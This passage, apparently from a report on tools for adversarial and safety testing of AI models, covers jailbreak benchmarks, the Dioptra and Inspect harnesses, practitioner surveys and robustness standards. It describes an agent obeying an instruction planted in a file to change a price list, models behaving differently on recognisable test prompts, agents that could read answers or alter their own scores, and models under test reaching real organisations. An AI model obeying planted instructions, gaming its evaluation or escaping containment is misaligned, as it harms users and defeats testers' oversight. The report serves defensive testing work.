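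The jailbreak benchmark's public prompts could distort the resilience gap as well. Suppose a system gives violating answers to 10% of plain prompts and 25% of attacked ones. Its developer then trains it to refuse the 1,200 public prompts. The plain rate might fall to 2%, while the attacked rate, which is measured on rewritten prompts, falls only to 22%. The gap would grow from 15 points to 20, even though the system had become slightly safer.

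Hidden prompts prevent this as long as they stay hidden, but testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires sending the prompts there, where the developer could keep them. Outsiders also have to trust the result. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that the UK AI Safety Institute had published results for five unnamed models, and that nobody else could check the tests that private evaluators ran for Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

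The US government has nevertheless helped to develop a hidden test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI built DualChem with the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale has run it on about 30 models. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. That is plausible, but Fenkell gave no figures, and Scale has an interest in promoting its own hidden test.

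AILuminate's two parallel sets can be used to measure the effect. If a system does much better on the practice set than on the hidden one, its developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts or very similar ones. This comparison isn't possible with the jailbreak benchmark because it uses only the practice set.

Keeping test prompts secret does not help if a model can recognise a test by its style. Test prompts are often blunter than real users' messages, and a model might refuse them for that reason but answer the same request when it is worded normally. HarmBench provides some indirect evidence of this. Its attacks succeeded considerably more often on requests with realistic background material, as would happen if models had learned to refuse prompts that look like tests. But the background material may instead make the harm harder to notice.

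DualChem's results also show that models still answered most of the questions they identified as having a possible dangerous use. To find out whether a model treats tests differently from real use, a developer could rewrite a sample of the prompts in the style of real users' messages, keep the requests the same, and check whether the model refuses less often.

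## Dioptra and Inspect: test software built by governments

HarmBench and AILuminate supply prompts and a way of judging the answers. A tester also needs a harness to run the tests and record the results. The US standards institute NIST publishes one called Dioptra, and the UK AI Security Institute publishes another called Inspect. Both are free, open-source and based on Python. Dioptra began with attacks on image classifiers, while Inspect has always been for language models.

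### Where Dioptra came from

NIST's cybersecurity centre built Dioptra to try out attacks and defences. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues wrote in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (2021) that its purpose was better measurement, which would eventually help to secure machine-learning systems. Booth showed the first version to a federal advisory board in July 2022. According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), NIST advised users to start with their assumptions about threats and deployment, then pick the relevant attacks. NIST also asked whether the product needed machine learning.

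The software stayed in pre-release until 26 July 2024, when NIST published version 1.0.0, as SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports. That version added a web interface, user accounts and tracking of every element of an experiment. The release helped NIST meet its obligations under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST has continued to work on the tool. NIST's package page, *Dioptra*, lists 1.1.0 as the latest release.

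The problem Dioptra addresses is the number of combinations. In NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), the examples of parts that a tester can combine include five network architectures, three image collections, four attacks on a trained model and four defences. With one defence or none, that makes

$$5 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 = 300$$

experiments before anyone changes the perturbation budget. Some of the pairings make no sense, but a tester would struggle to keep track of even a tenth of them by hand. NIST's *Motivation* gives this as the reason for a modular design, since researchers had mostly tested defences under a narrow range of conditions.

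### How a Dioptra experiment fits together

Suppose a developer wants to know whether smoothing images protects a classifier against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The table shows how Dioptra would divide the work, based on the definitions in NIST's *Dioptra Components*.

| Part | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A Python function that the user has registered | Load the images, smooth them, run FGSM or measure accuracy |
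| Entrypoint | A reusable workflow that links tasks | Load, attack, smooth, measure |
| Job | One run of an entrypoint with chosen settings | The workflow with ε = 2/255 |
| Artifact | An output saved to disk | The altered images |
| Metric | A number attached to one step of a job | Accuracy under attack |
| Snapshot | A stored version of any part | The FGSM code as it stood during the job |

The developer can try a larger budget by running another job with a larger ε, or try projected gradient descent by replacing the attack task and keeping the others. Each input and output has a declared type, so the software can catch a workflow that passes a model to a task that takes images.

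Dioptra runs whatever Python code the user registers, including attacks from an existing library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The user still has to choose a suitable attack. FGSM in this workflow alters the images without accounting for the smoothing step that follows, so the result will probably overstate the defence's robustness. A fair test requires someone to write a task for an adaptive attack, which would account for the smoothing.

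### What the records can and cannot settle

Researchers using CleverHans were asked to report the version and settings of every attack. Dioptra stores this information automatically, which helps explain why results change. In a hypothetical case, a classifier scores 44% under attack in March and 50% in June, after retraining. Dioptra's snapshots show that a colleague also edited the attack code in May. The developer can run the old attack on the retrained model to find out whether the six-point gain came from the retraining or the edit.

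A complete record does not improve a bad test. If the developer had used the TorchAttacks code that returned without attacking anything, Dioptra would have stored the meaningless result along with everything needed to repeat it.

The same is true of a badly chosen metric, as a privacy exercise NIST ran on a separate testbed shows. Participants tried to reconstruct genetic data from the updates a model sends out during training. The data used four columns for each genetic letter, with a one in the matching column and zeros in the other three. An attacker who guesses zero everywhere gets 75% of the entries right and learns nothing. NIST instead measured how well participants recovered the genes that could identify an individual, and accuracy on the first problem was below 10%. When NIST gave credit for correct zeros, accuracy rose to nearly the share of zeros in the data.

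The choice of attack mattered too. On a second problem, using dog DNA, the team separately asked the language model Claude and the research organisation MITRE to attack the data. Both took account of how the columns encoded the data, and accuracy reached as much as 40%. A developer who had run only the earlier attacks would have thought the data much safer.

### The link to the "Measure" function

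NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, organisations should choose methods and metrics for the risks they have identified, starting with the most significant, and document any risk they cannot or will not measure.

Dioptra supports this function by running tests and storing the results. It can't determine which risk is most significant, because that depends on where the model will be used. NIST's 2026 slides contrast a security checkpoint with a self-driving car. Staff at a checkpoint can tell someone to remove a printed patch designed to fool the camera, but nobody can inspect every sign along a road. The same patch attack on the same classifier could therefore matter much more to the car's developer.

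A Dioptra result also does not show that a developer has carried out the function properly. The framework covers safety, privacy, fairness and several other characteristics, and accuracy under attack relates mainly to security and resilience. NIST is revising the framework, so the details of Dioptra's link to it may change.

### What DARPA's GARD programme left behind

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded outside teams to work on the same problem. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to support theory, defences and ways of testing them. GARD funded Armory, a harness that runs attacks on defences under repeatable conditions, and additions to ART. The programme also included Google's self-study course on defences.

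GARD's code remained public after GARD ended. ART has continued as an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, and in 2025 AutoAdvExBench took its defences from the self-study course and published research. Such code needs maintenance to keep working with new versions of other software. The AutoAdvExBench team's trouble with old defence code suggests how quickly unmaintained code becomes unusable.

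### One Inspect evaluation, step by step

An Inspect evaluation is a task that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Tests of agents, which can act as well as write, also need tools and usually an isolated environment, called a sandbox, where the agent's commands run.

Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that works with office files. A user asks it to add up some sales figures, but one file contains an instruction, planted by an attacker, to change the company's price list. The tester wants to know how often the assistant obeys the attacker. In outline, the evaluation might look like this:

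```python
@task
def planted_instruction():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("cases.jsonl"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash(), text_editor()]),
        scorer=[price_list_unchanged(), correct_total()],
        sandbox="docker",
    )
```

**Dataset.** The file holds 100 cases. Each has a request, the files that go with it and the correct total.

The **solver** determines how the model gets from the request to a final answer. For a chatbot, it may just send the prompt and collect the reply. In this example, it runs a loop in which the model asks for a tool, Inspect runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The tester could instead use an existing agent, such as Claude Code, to test the product that people use. Two teams that use the same dataset with different solvers are running different tests.

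**Tools.** The assistant can run commands and edit text. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect also has built-in tools for Python, web search and operating a computer, and testers can add their own. The choice of tools affects the result, because an assistant without an editing tool or a command line could not change the price list.

Each case gets a new sandbox container with its own copy of the files, so a price list altered in the first case can't affect the second.

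**Scorer.** One scorer compares the price list with the original and records a failure if it has changed. The other checks the total, because an assistant that did nothing would get a perfect security score. The price list comparison needs no judge, but many evaluations have to score free text and use a language model as the judge, which introduces the errors that distort jailbreak results.

Inspect saves the messages, tool calls and scores in a log, and a viewer displays them. Suppose the price list changed in 18 of the 100 cases, for an attack success rate of 18%. The tester finds in the log that in 30 other cases the assistant stopped before it opened the file with the planted instruction. Those cases don't show whether the assistant would have resisted the instruction, so the tester excludes them. Among the remaining 70 cases, the rate is 18 out of 70, or about 26%.

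### Ready-made tests and recent changes

The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 evaluations that users can run on any model without writing code. It describes them as versions of popular language-model benchmarks and papers, so they include tests of ordinary ability as well as adversarial ones. The total doesn't show how often people run them or whether each test measures what it is meant to measure.

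The institute evaluates language models as well as publishing Inspect, so its own testers are the clearest example of the software's users. Inspect can also run coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which makes it useful to people who test those products, but doesn't mean that the companies use it themselves.

The UK AI Safety Institute, as the organisation was then called, introduced *Inspect* in its 2024 documentation through prompts, tools, conversations and model-graded answers. By 2026 the documentation also prominently covered external agents and multi-agent systems, and it named five sandbox systems. The package page now points coding agents to a documentation index, which makes it easier for a developer to have one write a new test.

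Inspect is developing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) came out on 20 May, still labelled beta. Frequent releases bring new features sooner, but a tester comparing this month's model with last month's should use the same version for both, as CleverHans advised for attacks.

### What is known about Dioptra's use

NIST is the best-documented user of Dioptra. In June 2026 it was using Dioptra to train and test StratoMod, a model that predicts where software is likely to make errors identifying genetic variants. It was also preparing a demonstration that tracks where genomic data comes from and what happens to it. These projects show that Dioptra works for more than image classifiers. They are weaker evidence that anyone relies on it for adversarial testing before a release, since NIST did not present StratoMod as a product awaiting approval.

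There is little evidence from outside NIST of how Dioptra has been used. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lets users submit examples of how they have applied a tool, but it has none for Dioptra. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media in 2024 that feedback from users had shaped the software, but did not name any of them.

Neither source includes a count of Dioptra's users. Anyone can download it without registering a use, and a company that finds a weakness in its own model has good reason not to disclose it. The catalogue entry may be empty only because nobody filled it in.

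A NIST presentation lists Dioptra separately from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the agency's unit for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2026). The list doesn't show whether CAISI uses Dioptra or has rejected it.

### Why uptake may differ

Inspect looks much more popular than Dioptra because it has more than 200 ready-made tests, while Dioptra has no submitted use cases. These figures count different things, but there are several reasons to expect a real difference in popularity.

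| | Dioptra | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| First purpose | Attacks on image classifiers | Evaluations of language models |
| Access a typical test needs | Often the model's parameters | Usually only its answers |
| Basic set-up | Several connected services, including a database and a job queue | One Python package |
| Main strength | A shared, versioned record of experiments | Quick construction of tests for chatbots and agents |

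The most important difference is probably the kind of model each tool tests. Companies that release chatbots want tests for chatbots, but Dioptra's standard examples use altered photographs. Many of its attacks also need gradients, which outside auditors often can't compute. Inspect only needs to send messages and read the replies, so an auditor can use it on a commercial model without special access.

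Adding a test also takes less work in Inspect than in Dioptra. An Inspect user installs a package and writes a short Python file like the one above. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* lists five steps for Dioptra, from writing the functions to running the job. The user first needs an account and a running worker, the program that executes jobs. A standard installation provides two workers, and Dioptra can run on a single computer, but the user still has more to learn before getting a result.

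The extra machinery is worthwhile for a team that runs hundreds of related experiments and needs to know later exactly what it did. It is less useful so far to an auditor with several clients. Dioptra has user accounts, but its documentation describes only one group of users, called "public", and the package page lists access controls as still to come. To hide one client's model from people working for another, an auditor would probably need separate installations.

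Staff who use their own software have a strong reason to fix whatever slows them down. The UK institute's testers evaluate new language models, so they soon notice if Inspect can't handle a new kind of agent. Dioptra's developers have used it for genomics, which will expose different problems. If CAISI's testers used Dioptra regularly, they might push its development towards language models.

Timing also mattered. Both tools became generally available in 2024, but Dioptra's basic design is at least three years older. When NIST first documented Dioptra, research on attacks usually focused on image classifiers, and ChatGPT did not exist. By the time version 1.0.0 came out, testers of language models already had HarmBench.

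These causes are hard to tell apart because all of them favour Inspect. A good set of language-model tests for Dioptra would help separate them. If users then adopted Dioptra, the kind of model it tested had been the main obstacle. If they still preferred Inspect, the work of setting up Dioptra would be a more likely explanation.

### Why an agent needs a sandbox

A chatbot's dangerous answer in a test is only text in a log, but an agent can delete files, install programs or send data to another computer. If the agent's commands run directly on the tester's machine, they can cause actual harm during the test.

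Adversarial tests make a model more likely to issue unsafe commands, because the tester picks cases in which it may behave badly and may switch off some of its safeguards to learn what it could do without them. The test harness has to treat the model's commands as unsafe, even when the model usually behaves well.

It helps to keep the model, the harness and the agent's commands separate. The model may run on its developer's servers. The harness runs on the tester's computer, with the correct answers and the passwords needed to reach the model. The agent's commands should run in a sandbox that contains only what the case requires. An agent that can reach the harness could read the answers or change its own score, so poor isolation can spoil a result even when it harms no one outside the test.

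Inspect can connect to several kinds of sandbox, including Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox. Docker runs commands in a container, which has its own files but usually shares the core of the host's operating system. Proxmox can run a virtual machine with its own operating system. A virtual machine generally gives stronger isolation but uses more memory and takes longer to start, which matters when a test has thousands of cases.

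Neither kind of sandbox isolates an agent from the internet if the tester leaves the connection open. A container with network access protects the files on the tester's computer, but not other people's servers. The sandbox also does not limit tools that run outside it on the tester's computer.

Closing every network connection can make a test unrealistic. An agent may need to download a program or look up documentation, and one that fails because a package is missing may look safer than it is. Testers can copy what the agent needs into the sandbox in advance, or build a small private network with imitation websites. This takes time, so testers are tempted to allow access to the real internet instead.

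In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations. The stated causes included misconfigured evaluations. Isolation software can work as configured and still fail to contain an agent if the tester chose the wrong settings, so these disclosures are not in themselves evidence against Inspect or any other particular harness.

Developers therefore need to test the sandbox before they put a model in it. They can run a simple script inside the sandbox that tries to send a message to an outside server they control. If the message arrives, the isolation has failed. They should run the script again after every change to the network or the tools.

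Inspect also lets a tester set approval rules, which can stop a tool call or refer it to a person before it runs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Reference*. A person can review a few risky actions, but not every command in a test with thousands of cases. Approval is therefore best as a second barrier, behind a sandbox that blocks network access by default and contains no real passwords.

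## What keeps practitioners from using the tools

Researchers have asked people who build machine-learning systems whether they test models before releasing them. The answers are better evidence than download counts and GitHub stars, which don't show whether any testing happened. Most of these studies date from 2020 to 2023, when the usual product was a classifier or a forecast, so they are a poor guide to companies that now release chatbots.

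### What developers told researchers

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, talking to a model developer and a security specialist at each. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28.)

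That sample had no start-ups. A year later, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) used 15 interviews at European start-ups, in which participants also drew diagrams. It reports that most participants did not understand adversarial machine learning well enough to secure a system in use.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, the study most directly relevant to testing before release. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, or considered doing so, and only one had ever put a defence in place. The interviews show how this happens, but 21 freelancers are not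 enough to establish how common it is across the industry.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues ran two larger surveys. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked 139 practitioners about the attacks they had seen and the ones they feared. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. The 2022 survey recruited partly from an online community for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), so its participants probably knew more about attacks than most developers.

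*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses new interviews with industry professionals to examine whether a background in security makes people more concerned, and whether time, money and model accuracy affect what they adopt. Less is known about how teams test language models. The 2023 survey deliberately left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Teams that use only these products may find testing easier, since a harness like Inspect needs only a model's answers, but they could still lack time, expertise or a clear idea of who is responsible.

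### No visible threat and nobody in charge

One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the main dangers were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". In the 2022 survey, about half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely.

The participants' experience mostly supported their view. Of the 139, 24 said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning, three by evasion and two by poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted were deliberate. Other incidents were ordinary computer crime, such as intruders using company machines to mine cryptocurrency.

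However, companies may miss attacks because they aren't looking for them. None of the developers Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about attacks were more worried about them, although worried people may read more about the subject. Organisations that had suffered an incident had more safeguards, which suggests that some wait for an incident before acting.

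Even a worried company may have nobody assigned to test the model. Mink and colleagues found that machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other and that responsibility for defending models was unclear. One engineer said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." Some companies expected their suppliers to deal with the problem. In 2020, ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts also assumed that TensorFlow and PyTorch were safe because large companies had released them, but a well-tested framework doesn't make the models built with it robust.

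An attack library is of little use to people who don't know which attack or settings to choose. This expertise is scarce partly because the developers learned what their projects, certificates and degrees required, which rarely included attacks on machine learning. The main exception worked for a defence contractor and saw such attacks regularly, but even there the team usually had to raise the subject with clients. This participant guessed that one practitioner in ten could read the academic papers. Others had heard about attacks from podcasts and blogs, which covered attacks better than defences. Three had come across the subject at university, but none of them could describe a defence in concrete terms.

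### Attacks that don't match the danger

When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt an organisation most, ten answers named poisoning, six model stealing and only two adversarial examples. Public tools focus instead on evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 of these tools and found that evasion made up 89.1% of the attacks they supported. A bank worried mainly about someone tampering with its training data would find much less to choose from.

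The tools can also assume an unusually powerful attacker. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they studied were possible against some real systems, but that research often assumed attackers had more access than is realistic. Outsiders usually could either query a model and see its output or had no access to it. Black-box attacks in the literature often needed more queries than a company would allow, and poisoning attacks needed control of more training data than an outsider would have.

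Suppose a payment company locks an account after ten rejected transactions. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, makes up to 5,000 queries per input, so an attacker would need about 500 accounts to run it in full if nearly all the queries were rejected. The standard test still measures how fragile the model is, but the company also needs to know how often an attack succeeds within ten queries. It can measure this by lowering the query limit, but only if someone on the team knows the limit matters.

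### Why image attacks fail on tables

Many machine-learning models used in business take tables of customers, transactions or sensor readings as input. An attack built for images can change a row so that it describes something impossible. For example, a lender's model might use an applicant's income, number of dependants and employment status, with status stored in three columns that hold a 1 for the status that applies and 0 for the others. An attack allowed to change each value by up to 0.1 could turn that 1 into 0.9, which doesn't correspond to any employment status.

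| Column | Original | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dependants | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Employed | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Retired | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

No real applicant has 1.9 dependants or is one-tenth retired, so if the model rejects this altered row, the tester has found a failure that no real application could cause. The last column shows the row repaired by rounding the dependants and keeping only the largest employment value, which removes most of the attack. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem. Above 0.5, the repair can turn an employed applicant into a retired one, but income can also move by more than half its range, so no single ε suits all the features.

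*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, an open-source tool built to deal with this. It offers each of its five attacks with and without this kind of repair, and four of the five need only the model's outputs. AURORA also gives less weight to successes that required an implausibly large change. It adds up the changes to a row and compares the total with a threshold calculated from the data. A success counts in full up to the threshold and for a tenth at twice the threshold.

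The threshold is lenient because it allows a change of 2 for every categorical feature, which is enough to move someone from one category to another (one column falls to 0 and another rises to 1). An applicant could therefore change job, marital status and region at once and still count as realistic. As Silva and colleagues describe the rule, the extra penalty for impossible rows also applies only above the threshold, so without the repair step, someone listed as both employed and retired could count in full.

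A better formula would not fully solve this, because only someone who knows how the lender checks applications can say which columns an attacker controls. For example, applicants can lie about their income more easily than they can alter a credit record held by another company.

### Getting research code into a working pipeline

Research code also has to work with the company's own software. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 published defences for security, privacy and fairness, and integrated 11 into one system. Before adding a defence, they checked that it ran, gave roughly the published result and produced output that other software could use. One method for finding suspicious training examples, for instance, produced only a list of labels, so it needed extra code to turn the list into a cleaned dataset.

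These were defences rather than test tools, but attack libraries have similar problems with formats, model types and old dependencies. Even code that runs may be wrong, as AttackBench showed. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted attacks to run automatically whenever a developer changed a model, like ordinary software tests. That would save staff time, but someone would have to keep the attack code compatible with everything around it.

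### How long the tools last

Owotogbe and colleagues measured how many tools receive this maintenance. They started with 11 well-known tools and added 17 from 334 candidates, which they found by searching GitHub with 43 terms and checked by hand. On 21 January 2026, they classed five of the 28 tools as active, 22 as inactive and one as archived, meaning its owner had made it read-only.

A tool counted as active if someone had changed the main version of its code in the previous 180 days, that is, since 25 July 2025. The table shows some of the results. A star is roughly a GitHub user's bookmark.

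| Tool | Stars | Last change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 2023 | Inactive |
| ART | 5,784 | 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 2024 | Inactive |
| PromptBench | 2,771 | 2024 | Archived |
| AutoAttack | 733 | 2023 | Inactive |
| DEEPSEC | 226 | 2019 | Inactive |
| SecML-Torch | 102 | 2025 | Active |

CleverHans has the most stars of any tool in the study, but nobody had changed its main code for more than two years. Stars accumulate over time, so they are weak evidence of a tool's current condition. For example, eighteen more users starred DEEPSEC in 2025, six years after Carlini advised against relying on it.

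The median time from a tool's first change to inactivity was 40.63 months. This estimate excludes the archived tool and allows for the five that are still active. A tool counted as inactive 180 days after its last change, so the typical tool received its last change about 34.7 months after its first, which is probably why one paragraph of the paper gives that figure as the median. About 30% of tools were still active after five years.

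Inactive tools can still be usable. Six of the 22 last changed in 2025, less than seven months before the cut-off. Others may be finished. AutoAttack, for example, is supposed to stay the same, because a new attack or setting would make old and new scores incomparable. Developers may also be working on a branch that the rule doesn't count. But TensorFlow and PyTorch keep changing, so a library that nobody updates may eventually stop running or give wrong results. Like any attack library, an old tool needs a trial run on a public model with a known score.

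The study's list doesn't include Inspect, HarmBench or α,β-CROWN, and only three of the 28 tools were designed for large language models. Its figures therefore describe the older attack libraries better than the tools chatbot developers are likely to use.

### Computing cost and what to do with a score

The computation required doesn't explain why so few developers test at all. Running the fast gradient sign method on a set of test images takes about as much computation as one round of training on the same images, so anyone who can train a classifier can run it. Most of the developers in the 2023 interviews weren't doing even that. Computation matters more to a team that already tests and is considering a verifier, which may take 1,000 seconds on a single image.

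A more basic problem is that a company can't decide what to do from a score alone. An engineer told Siva Kumar and colleagues that no system would be immune to attack, and asked what performance to expect and what the worst outcome would be. A robust accuracy of 58% isn't enough to answer either question. It could be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs but disastrous for one used at a border crossing.

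In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) criticize ART and similar tools for measuring an attack's success but not how feasible it is against a particular system or how much harm it would do. Their method starts with a questionnaire about the system and one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. It combines the answers with success rates from published research to produce a ranked list of risks. They tested it on six applications, and experts largely agreed with the rankings.

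A ranking helps a company decide what to test first, but it doesn't set the score at which the company should delay a release. The published success rates may also come from models quite unlike the one the company is testing. There is little research on how practitioners interpret test reports. Talluri reviewed nine works on robustness testing and found no study of this.

### When other risks should come first

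Some companies are right not to use these tools. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that an organisation can change the system around a model, or decide that the risk is acceptable, instead of making the model itself robust. For example, a bank could have a person review large transfers, so fooling the fraud model would not be enough to steal much money.

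Practitioners in the 2022 survey gave similar reasons for considering evasion irrelevant. They said in eleven answers that an attacker couldn't reach the inputs, in ten that the attack didn't apply to how they used the model, and in seven that nobody would have a motive. Several of the developers interviewed in 2023 forecast sales or finances from internal data. To alter an input, an attacker would usually need access to the company's own records, and could use that access to do more harm in simpler ways.

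Grosse and colleagues argue that a company will pay for a defence only if it costs less than the expected loss. In a hypothetical case, an attack would cost a firm $500,000 and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Spending $40,000 a year on testing and repairs would be a mistake, and stronger passwords might be a much better use of the money. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year and the testing could easily be worthwhile.

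This argument holds only if someone has competently estimated the chance of an attack. Five of the answers that dismissed evasion were about the quality of the training data, which evasion doesn't alter. Some models also face opponents every day. One participant had watched users try different comments to learn what set off a spam filter, then share what they found. A company that runs a spam filter, a malware detector or a fraud model can't reasonably say that nobody has a motive to attack it.

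### Whether the law creates demand

Legal duties could change what companies do, because developers respond to requirements. One of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had obtained certificates mainly to convince large clients that the company took data privacy seriously. But the requirements participants had to meet rarely covered attacks on models.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address where appropriate. It doesn't specify an attack to run, a perturbation budget or a passing score, so a developer who ran a weak test and one who ran AutoAttack with an adaptive attack could both claim to have considered adversarial examples. Talluri's tool matches its tests to parts of the Act,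 which may help with paperwork, but a match can't show that a model is robust enough because the Act doesn't define how robust a model must be.

Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply that detail. If a developer follows a standard that the EU has recognised, regulators presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the standards, missed their original deadline of April 2025. The work is hard partly because the law and the research use different terms. Talluri credits Panfili and colleagues with the first systematic attempt to connect Article 15 with what researchers mean by robustness. Panfili and colleagues also found legal problems for the standards.

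The EU has also postponed the duties, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The invented lender would therefore have until December 2027, and would then need a test suited to tabular data, which most of the older libraries don't provide.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards already covers the robustness of neural networks. The first part, from 2021, is an overview. The second, from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods such as those in α,β-CROWN, which could help a developer who already knows what to prove. But following an ISO standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

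Large customers could act sooner than regulators. A hospital buying an image classifier could specify in the contract the attack to test against, the attack budget, the software version and the minimum score. But the developers in the 2023 interviews doubted that their clients knew enough about such attacks to ask for these tests.

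## The case for standard attacks, and what a shared toolkit needs

A buyer who wants to write a robustness test into a contract must decide which parts of the test to fix. Each of the seven cases fixes something different.

| Case | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Who checks it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Attack code | Choice of attack, settings, test data | Any user who reads the code | The researchers who wrote it |
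| AutoAttack and RobustBench | Attacks, settings, images and budget | The model, within the ranking's rules | The maintainers, and outsiders who find stronger attacks | The maintainers, who run the tests |
| AttackBench | Test networks, computing limit and scoring | The attack code under test | Its own team, one of whom wrote a library it ranks | The research team |
| α,β-CROWN | Method of proof | Property, time limit, tuning | Competition organisers and rival tools | A university-led team, and users who need a Gurobi licence |
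| VNN-LIB and VNN-COMP | Question format, problems and scoring | Method of proof | Rival tools, and problems with known answers | The organisers, with help from two companies |
| HarmBench and AILuminate | Prompts and judge | The system under test | Anyone for HarmBench, mainly MLCommons for AILuminate | A research team and a consortium |
| Dioptra and Inspect | Workflow and records | Attack, data, scoring rule | The institutes' staff and outside users | The US and UK governments |

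The attack tools in the first three rows depend on the researchers who built them, while Dioptra, Inspect and AILuminate have institutions behind them.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for standardising attack algorithms has four premises:

1. People who decide whether to release, buy or permit a model need results they can compare.
2. Results are comparable only if they come from the same test.
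3. A developer who chooses the test tends to choose a weak one.
4. Everyone can check and improve a shared test.

The conclusion is that developers should run standard attacks instead of choosing their own.

The need for comparison is clearest when a buyer is choosing between two models. A developer with one model and a required score needs it too, because a score of 60% under attack means little unless the attack is named. A stronger attack may lower the score by another ten points. Proofs are an exception, because a sound proof is valid whichever verifier produced it.

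Comparable results don't always need the same test. VNN-COMP compares verifiers that use different methods by giving them the same problems. Successful attacks don't need the same test either, since an adversarial example counts against a model no matter how someone found it. But if two testers find no adversarial examples, readers can't tell whose search was more thorough unless both ran the same one.

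The same search can be thorough on one model and poor on another. AutoAttack's estimate of robustness was nearly exact for one classifier of handwritten digits but far too high for k-Winners-Take-All. A ranking of those two models based on AutoAttack would partly reflect where the attack is weak. Judges cause the same problem in tests of language models when they misjudge one system's answers more often than another's.

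Croce and Hein's re-evaluation is good evidence that developers' own tests are weak, though most of the gaps it found were small. Those developers were researchers with a paper to publish, whereas a company that would lose money in an attack has more reason to look for failures, although few practitioners in the interview studies looked for them. Developers also know best which part of their model might block an attack, so a rule that gave them no say in choosing tests would waste that knowledge.

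As for the last premise, people can check a shared test, but they may not bother. Researchers were still citing DEEPSEC three years after Carlini published its faults. Checking has worked better where somebody gains from it. Outsiders can correct a RobustBench score with a stronger attack, and VNN-COMP teams can lower a rival's score by disproving its claims.

The premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that developers should share the question, the code and the record format, and that they should all run one fixed set of attacks and then test further.

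### A minimum test or proof of safety

Croce and Hein proposed only a minimum test. The difference between a minimum test and a sufficient one matters more once developers start designing models to pass the minimum test.

In a hypothetical example, developers submit 100 models for approval, and 30 are fragile, meaning less robust than the rules require. A standard suite exposes 24 of the 30. Of the 76 that pass, 6 are fragile, or about 8%. A few years later, developers have learned to keep designs that score well on the suite, and it exposes only 10 of the 30 fragile models in a new batch of 100. Now 90 models pass and 20 of them are fragile, or about 22%. The suite is the same, and every model that fails it is still fragile, but a pass is much weaker evidence of robustness than before.

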